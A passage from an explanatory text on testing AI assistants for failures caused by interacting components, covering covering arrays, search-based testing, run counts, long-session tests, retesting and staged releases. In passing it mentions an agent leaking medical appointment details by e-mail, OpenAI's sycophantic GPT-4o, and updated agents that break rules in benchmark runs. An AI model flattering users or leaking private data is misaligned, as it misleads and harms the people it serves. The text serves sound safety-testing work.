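Three components can be switched on and off in eight combinations, so six configurations can't cover them all. In the example, 30 of the 120 triples are never on together, including the calendar, e-mail and memory. The six configurations therefore can't reveal a leak in which the memory stores the name of a clinic, the calendar supplies an appointment there, and the e-mail tool sends both to a colleague.

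A seventh configuration with all ten components on includes every triple at once. It is also worth adding because many customers will use the complete product, and the original six configurations never have more than six components on. But one component can hide a fault in others, as a display change hid the deletion bug in Claude Code. The Linux studies therefore suggested also testing with everything on except one feature. Doing that for each of the ten components brings the total to 17 configurations.

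The developer also can't identify the cause from a failing configuration alone. If configuration 2 fails, the cause might be any of the 15 pairs of components that were on together, or equally a component that was off. The developer can rule out pairs of settings that also occurred in passing configurations, provided the failure occurs reliably, and then switch components one at a time.

Covering arrays do not specify how long a test should run. The six configurations cover the tracker and the memory being on together and not being on together, but whether a test detects the constructed distress loop depends on how many turns the test lasts.

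### Searching for failures

A search-based method uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It scores each test by how close the system came to failing, keeps the highest-scoring tests, and alters and combines them to make new ones. This suits systems whose important conditions are quantities, such as speeds and distances, which a list of on/off settings can't represent well.

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to a simulated car with four driving features. One kept a safe distance from the car ahead, one obeyed traffic signs, one braked for pedestrians, and one braked for other obstacles. An integration component chose which command to follow when the features' commands conflicted. The search varied the starting positions and speeds of the cars and a pedestrian,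 the position of a traffic sign, and the amount of fog.

The score had three stages. A test first had to reach a particular branch of the integration component's decision rules. It then had to make that component overrule the responsible feature with a less safe command, such as weaker braking. Finally, it had to break a safety requirement, for example by hitting the pedestrian. The researchers counted a violation by the complete system as an interaction failure only if the responsible feature met the requirement when running alone in the same situation.

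They compared this with two simpler scores on two versions of the car's software. Each search lasted 12 hours, and the table shows the average number of interaction failures over 20 searches.

| What the score rewarded | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching every branch | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reaching every branch and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both, plus unsafe overruling | 5.9 | 7.2 |

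All three searches reached every branch of the integration component, so a developer measuring only code coverage would have judged them equally thorough. The researchers showed four randomly chosen failures to the company's engineers, who had not known about them, agreed that interactions had caused them, and could see how to change the rules. This is unusually direct evidence that a method finds real faults, although four is a small sample and every failure occurred in a simulator.

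The experiment used 1,440 hours of computing, and the method needs access to the integration component's decision rules. In most AI assistants, the language generator does much of the integrating, and nobody can list its decision branches. The other two stages are easier to apply to these assistants, because a developer can still score how close an agent came to breaking a requirement and whether it overruled a component responsible for safety.

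Later work on cars tested interactions between whole vehicles rather than between features. In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car that avoids a vehicle following a script but collides when a second self-driving car takes that vehicle's place, because each car reacts to the other. Their search rewards scenarios that make the cars change their plans in many different ways while using as few cars as possible. It produced a greater variety of interactions than the earlier method they compared it with. Testing an AI agent against a scripted user, or a scripted version of another agent, could miss similar failures.

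*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, by Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), extends the earlier search method *STELLAR* (2026). Their program chooses features of a request, such as its topic, politeness and spelling mistakes. A language model turns these into a sentence, the application answers, and an automatic check scores the answer. They ran more than a million tests on five systems, including prototypes from BMW. The table shows the average number of failures that two-hour searches found in applications using GPT-5.

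| Application | Guided search | Every group of four features | Random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, open-source | 209 | 49 | 56 |
| Navigation, BMW | 191 | 126 | 123 |
| Car controls, open-source | 133 | 66 | 40 |

The guided search in the table is the original STELLAR, which looks only for failures. It usually found the most failures, but they tended to be similar. In equal-sized samples of failures, it covered 72% of the types the researchers identified, compared with 78% for random testing. A version that also rewarded variety reached 78% but found fewer failures in total. On BMW's car controls, guided search was significantly better with only one of the three language models.

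The covering method did little better than random testing on navigation but clearly better on the open-source car controls. The gap narrows as more random tests are run, because they cover more combinations by chance. Six random configurations of ten components would miss about 32 of the 180 pairs of settings on average, but 24 configurations would usually miss none.

These experiments varied what the user said and kept the application's components the same, so they don't show how well search finds interactions between components. A developer could have the search vary the on/off settings too, then rerun each failure with components removed. The car-control tests already include a check for unwanted side effects, which tests whether the assistant changed any setting the user had not mentioned.

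The results are also only as reliable as the automatic checks. The language model that judged the answers scored 0.96 against human labels for car controls, but 0.71 for navigation and 0.79 for safety, on a scale where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms.

### Runs needed to see a rare failure

An AI agent may pass a test and then fail it when the test is repeated. Suppose a configuration fails with probability p on each run, independently. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a developer needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, that is about 300 runs.

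By the same calculation, if 300 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A single safe run is much weaker evidence, because an update that breaks a rule in 20% of runs will pass a single test four times out of five. It takes about 15 runs to be reasonably sure of catching such an update.

Testing the six configurations at 300 runs each takes 1,800 runs, while testing all 1,024 would take 307,200. At a dollar per run, as in the skill experiments, the six would cost $1,800 and the full set about $300,000.

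If switching components on and off is easy, a developer can make better use of the 1,800 runs by choosing a new random configuration for each one. Each pair is then on together in about 450 runs and each triple in about 225. A failure that needs three particular components, and occurs in 1% of the runs where all three are on, has about a 90% chance of appearing at least once. With the original six configurations, the chance would be zero for 30 of the triples, however many times the developer repeated them. The advantage depends on the other seven components having little effect on the failure.

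Repeating one request 300 times measures how often that request fails, while trying 300 different requests gives some idea of how often ordinary use fails. The person or program judging the runs can also make mistakes. If the judge misses half of the failures, the developer needs 600 runs instead of 300. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe runs and the true failure rate is also 1%, about half of its warnings will be false.

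### How uncertainty adds up

A failure with both components on doesn't prove that the combination caused it. Suppose the developer runs four configurations (neither component, each alone, and both) 300 times each and sees one failure, which occurs with both on. If all four configurations had the same failure rate, the chance of the failure occurring in that one would still be one in four. If there were three failures, the chance of all three occurring with both on would be one in 64. Three such failures would be fairly good evidence for an interaction, but anyone who checks many pairs of components should expect some results like this by chance.

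Measuring the size of an interaction takes more runs. Testers calculate the interaction effect by adding and subtracting the scores of four configurations, but the variances of those scores (their typical squared chance errors) all add up, even for the scores that are subtracted. If the four variances are equal, the margin of error for the interaction effect is twice the margin for a single score.

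The table assumes success rates near 50% and independent runs. The margins are 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| What the developer estimates | Configurations | Margin with 100 runs each | Total runs for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate | 1 | ±10 | about 400 |
| Effect of adding one component | 2 | ±14 | about 1,500 |
| Interaction of two components | 4 | ±20 | about 6,100 |
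| Interaction of three components | 8 | ±28 | about 25,000 |

Each additional component quadruples the total number of runs, because it doubles both the number of configurations and the runs each one needs. With 100 runs per configuration, a developer could easily miss a 15-point interaction effect, which would matter a great deal to users.

Giving every configuration the same requests usually helps, because hard requests then lower all the scores together, and much of that variation cancels when the scores are compared. Averaging over many pairs also helps. Yan and colleagues could detect changes of a few points because they had hundreds of pairs of skills, but that precision applies only to the average, not to any one pair. For most products, looking for violations of clear rules is more realistic than measuring every interaction effect.

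### Tests that last for many sessions

A state tracker or a memory can pass every short test and still cause problems after a month. To test for this, developers can run a simulated user through many conversations and keep the agent's stored state between them. Experiments by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that such tests find real faults, since one of their agents succeeded about half as often when it kept its rules from earlier tasks as when it discarded them.

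Comparing two versions of a system can shorten a long test. In the constructed distress loop with a five-turn delay, the score after ten turns is 0.72 with the memory connected and would be about 0.11 with it disconnected. This difference reveals the loop while the score alone still looks harmless, nine turns before it exceeds its starting value.

Starting the agent in a bad state can also save time. In the version of the loop with a threshold at 2, an agent that starts at 1.9 recovers and one that starts at 2.1 doesn't. A developer who tries several starting points, including extreme ones, may find the threshold without waiting for a conversation to reach it by chance. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders did something similar when they started their retrained model in the middle of a distressed reply. The weakness of this approach is that real users may never produce the planted state.

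Tests also need to cover the passage of time, because ChatGPT's outdated note about Singapore would look correct on the day of the trip. A tester could tell the assistant about a trip, advance the date by a month, and then ask for take-out food.

Long tests require many conversations because the turns within one history aren't independent, so a history of 100 conversations counts as one run. Detecting a failure that develops in 1% of histories would take about 300 histories, or 30,000 conversations. *FairSense* (2025) deals with a similar problem in checking the long-term fairness of systems that use machine learning. It simulates many possible futures for each configuration, so it uses a covering array to reduce the number of configurations, from 1,024 to 12 for ten on/off settings. Six would be enough to cover every pair of settings, and a well-chosen list of 12 could cover every triple.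 However, the simulations may be unrealistic, because simulated people may not become bored, annoyed or attached to an assistant in the way that real users do.

### Retesting after an update

A test result applies only to the versions tested. When one of ten components changes, the developer should at least rerun that component's tests, the invariant tests of the other nine, and the tests for the nine pairs in its row of the matrix. Removing a component is also a change, as Anthropic found when it removed a workaround that had been hiding another bug. Replacing the language model probably calls for a complete retest, since the interaction Liu reported between tool use and reflection changed from negative to positive with a larger model.

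Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of checking agents that keep updating themselves. One evaluates the whole agent again after each update, one retests only the behaviour that the update seems likely to affect, and the third is their own hypergraph of likely interactions. On AgentDojo, 22 of the 157 eligible combinations of a request and two updates failed without any checks. With each method, the results were:

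| Method | Test runs per update | Failures that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the whole agent (SHE) | 1,200 | 6 |
| Retest affected behaviour (HarnessLens) | 114 | 8 |
| Hypergraph | 82 | 2 |

Evaluating the whole agent took more than ten times as many runs as selective retesting and prevented only two more failures. Zhang and colleagues explain that even a test of the whole agent covers only the interactions that its test requests trigger. The hypergraph method's result depends on both its 82 runs and its checks on about a third of the agent's actions while the agent is working. The comparison therefore gives some support for choosing tests according to what changed, and more for continuing to check after release.

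Selective retesting depends on knowing what a change can affect. This is fairly easy for a calendar tool with a fixed list of outputs, but a new sentence in the system prompt could affect almost anything. Anthropic's 25-word limit, for example, made coding worse. Running a small fixed set of tests after every change, however minor it seems, gives some protection against misjudging its effects.

### Releasing to a few users first

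Some failures are too rare to find with a practical number of tests before release. Finding a failure that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 test conversations, but a popular assistant may have that many in a few minutes. In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, compares them with similar users who still have the old one, and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Choosing the users at random matters because enthusiasts who volunteer for early versions may use different components from other users.

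A staged release can reveal combinations that nobody thought to test, but it may include few examples of each. Suppose 5% of users have one optional component, 5% have another, and the choices are independent. Only one user in 400 then has both, so a trial with 10,000 users would include about 25 of them, and they might never make a request that causes a failure. The developer can include more users with unusual combinations, provided it weights the results accordingly when estimating how common a failure is.

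The developer must also be able to recognise the failure. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o with real users, but used measurements that favoured replies people liked. If only one affected user in 100 reports a problem, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will produce about one report per million conversations. The developer would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Invariant tests that run automatically on the new version's actions would find some failures much sooner, but they can't detect a leak that nobody has described.

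A week-long trial will miss most loops that take a month. Trials also expose people to any problems the earlier tests missed, so they are a poor way to test irreversible actions, such as sending details of a medical appointment to colleagues. In its first stage, an agent could draft such messages and wait for the user's approval.

Going back to the old version may not undo a failure. If the new version has written notes to a user's stored memory, the old version will read them. The developer therefore needs either to record which version wrote each note or to keep a copy of the memory from before the trial. The developer also needs to test the old version with the new notes before relying on it as a fallback.
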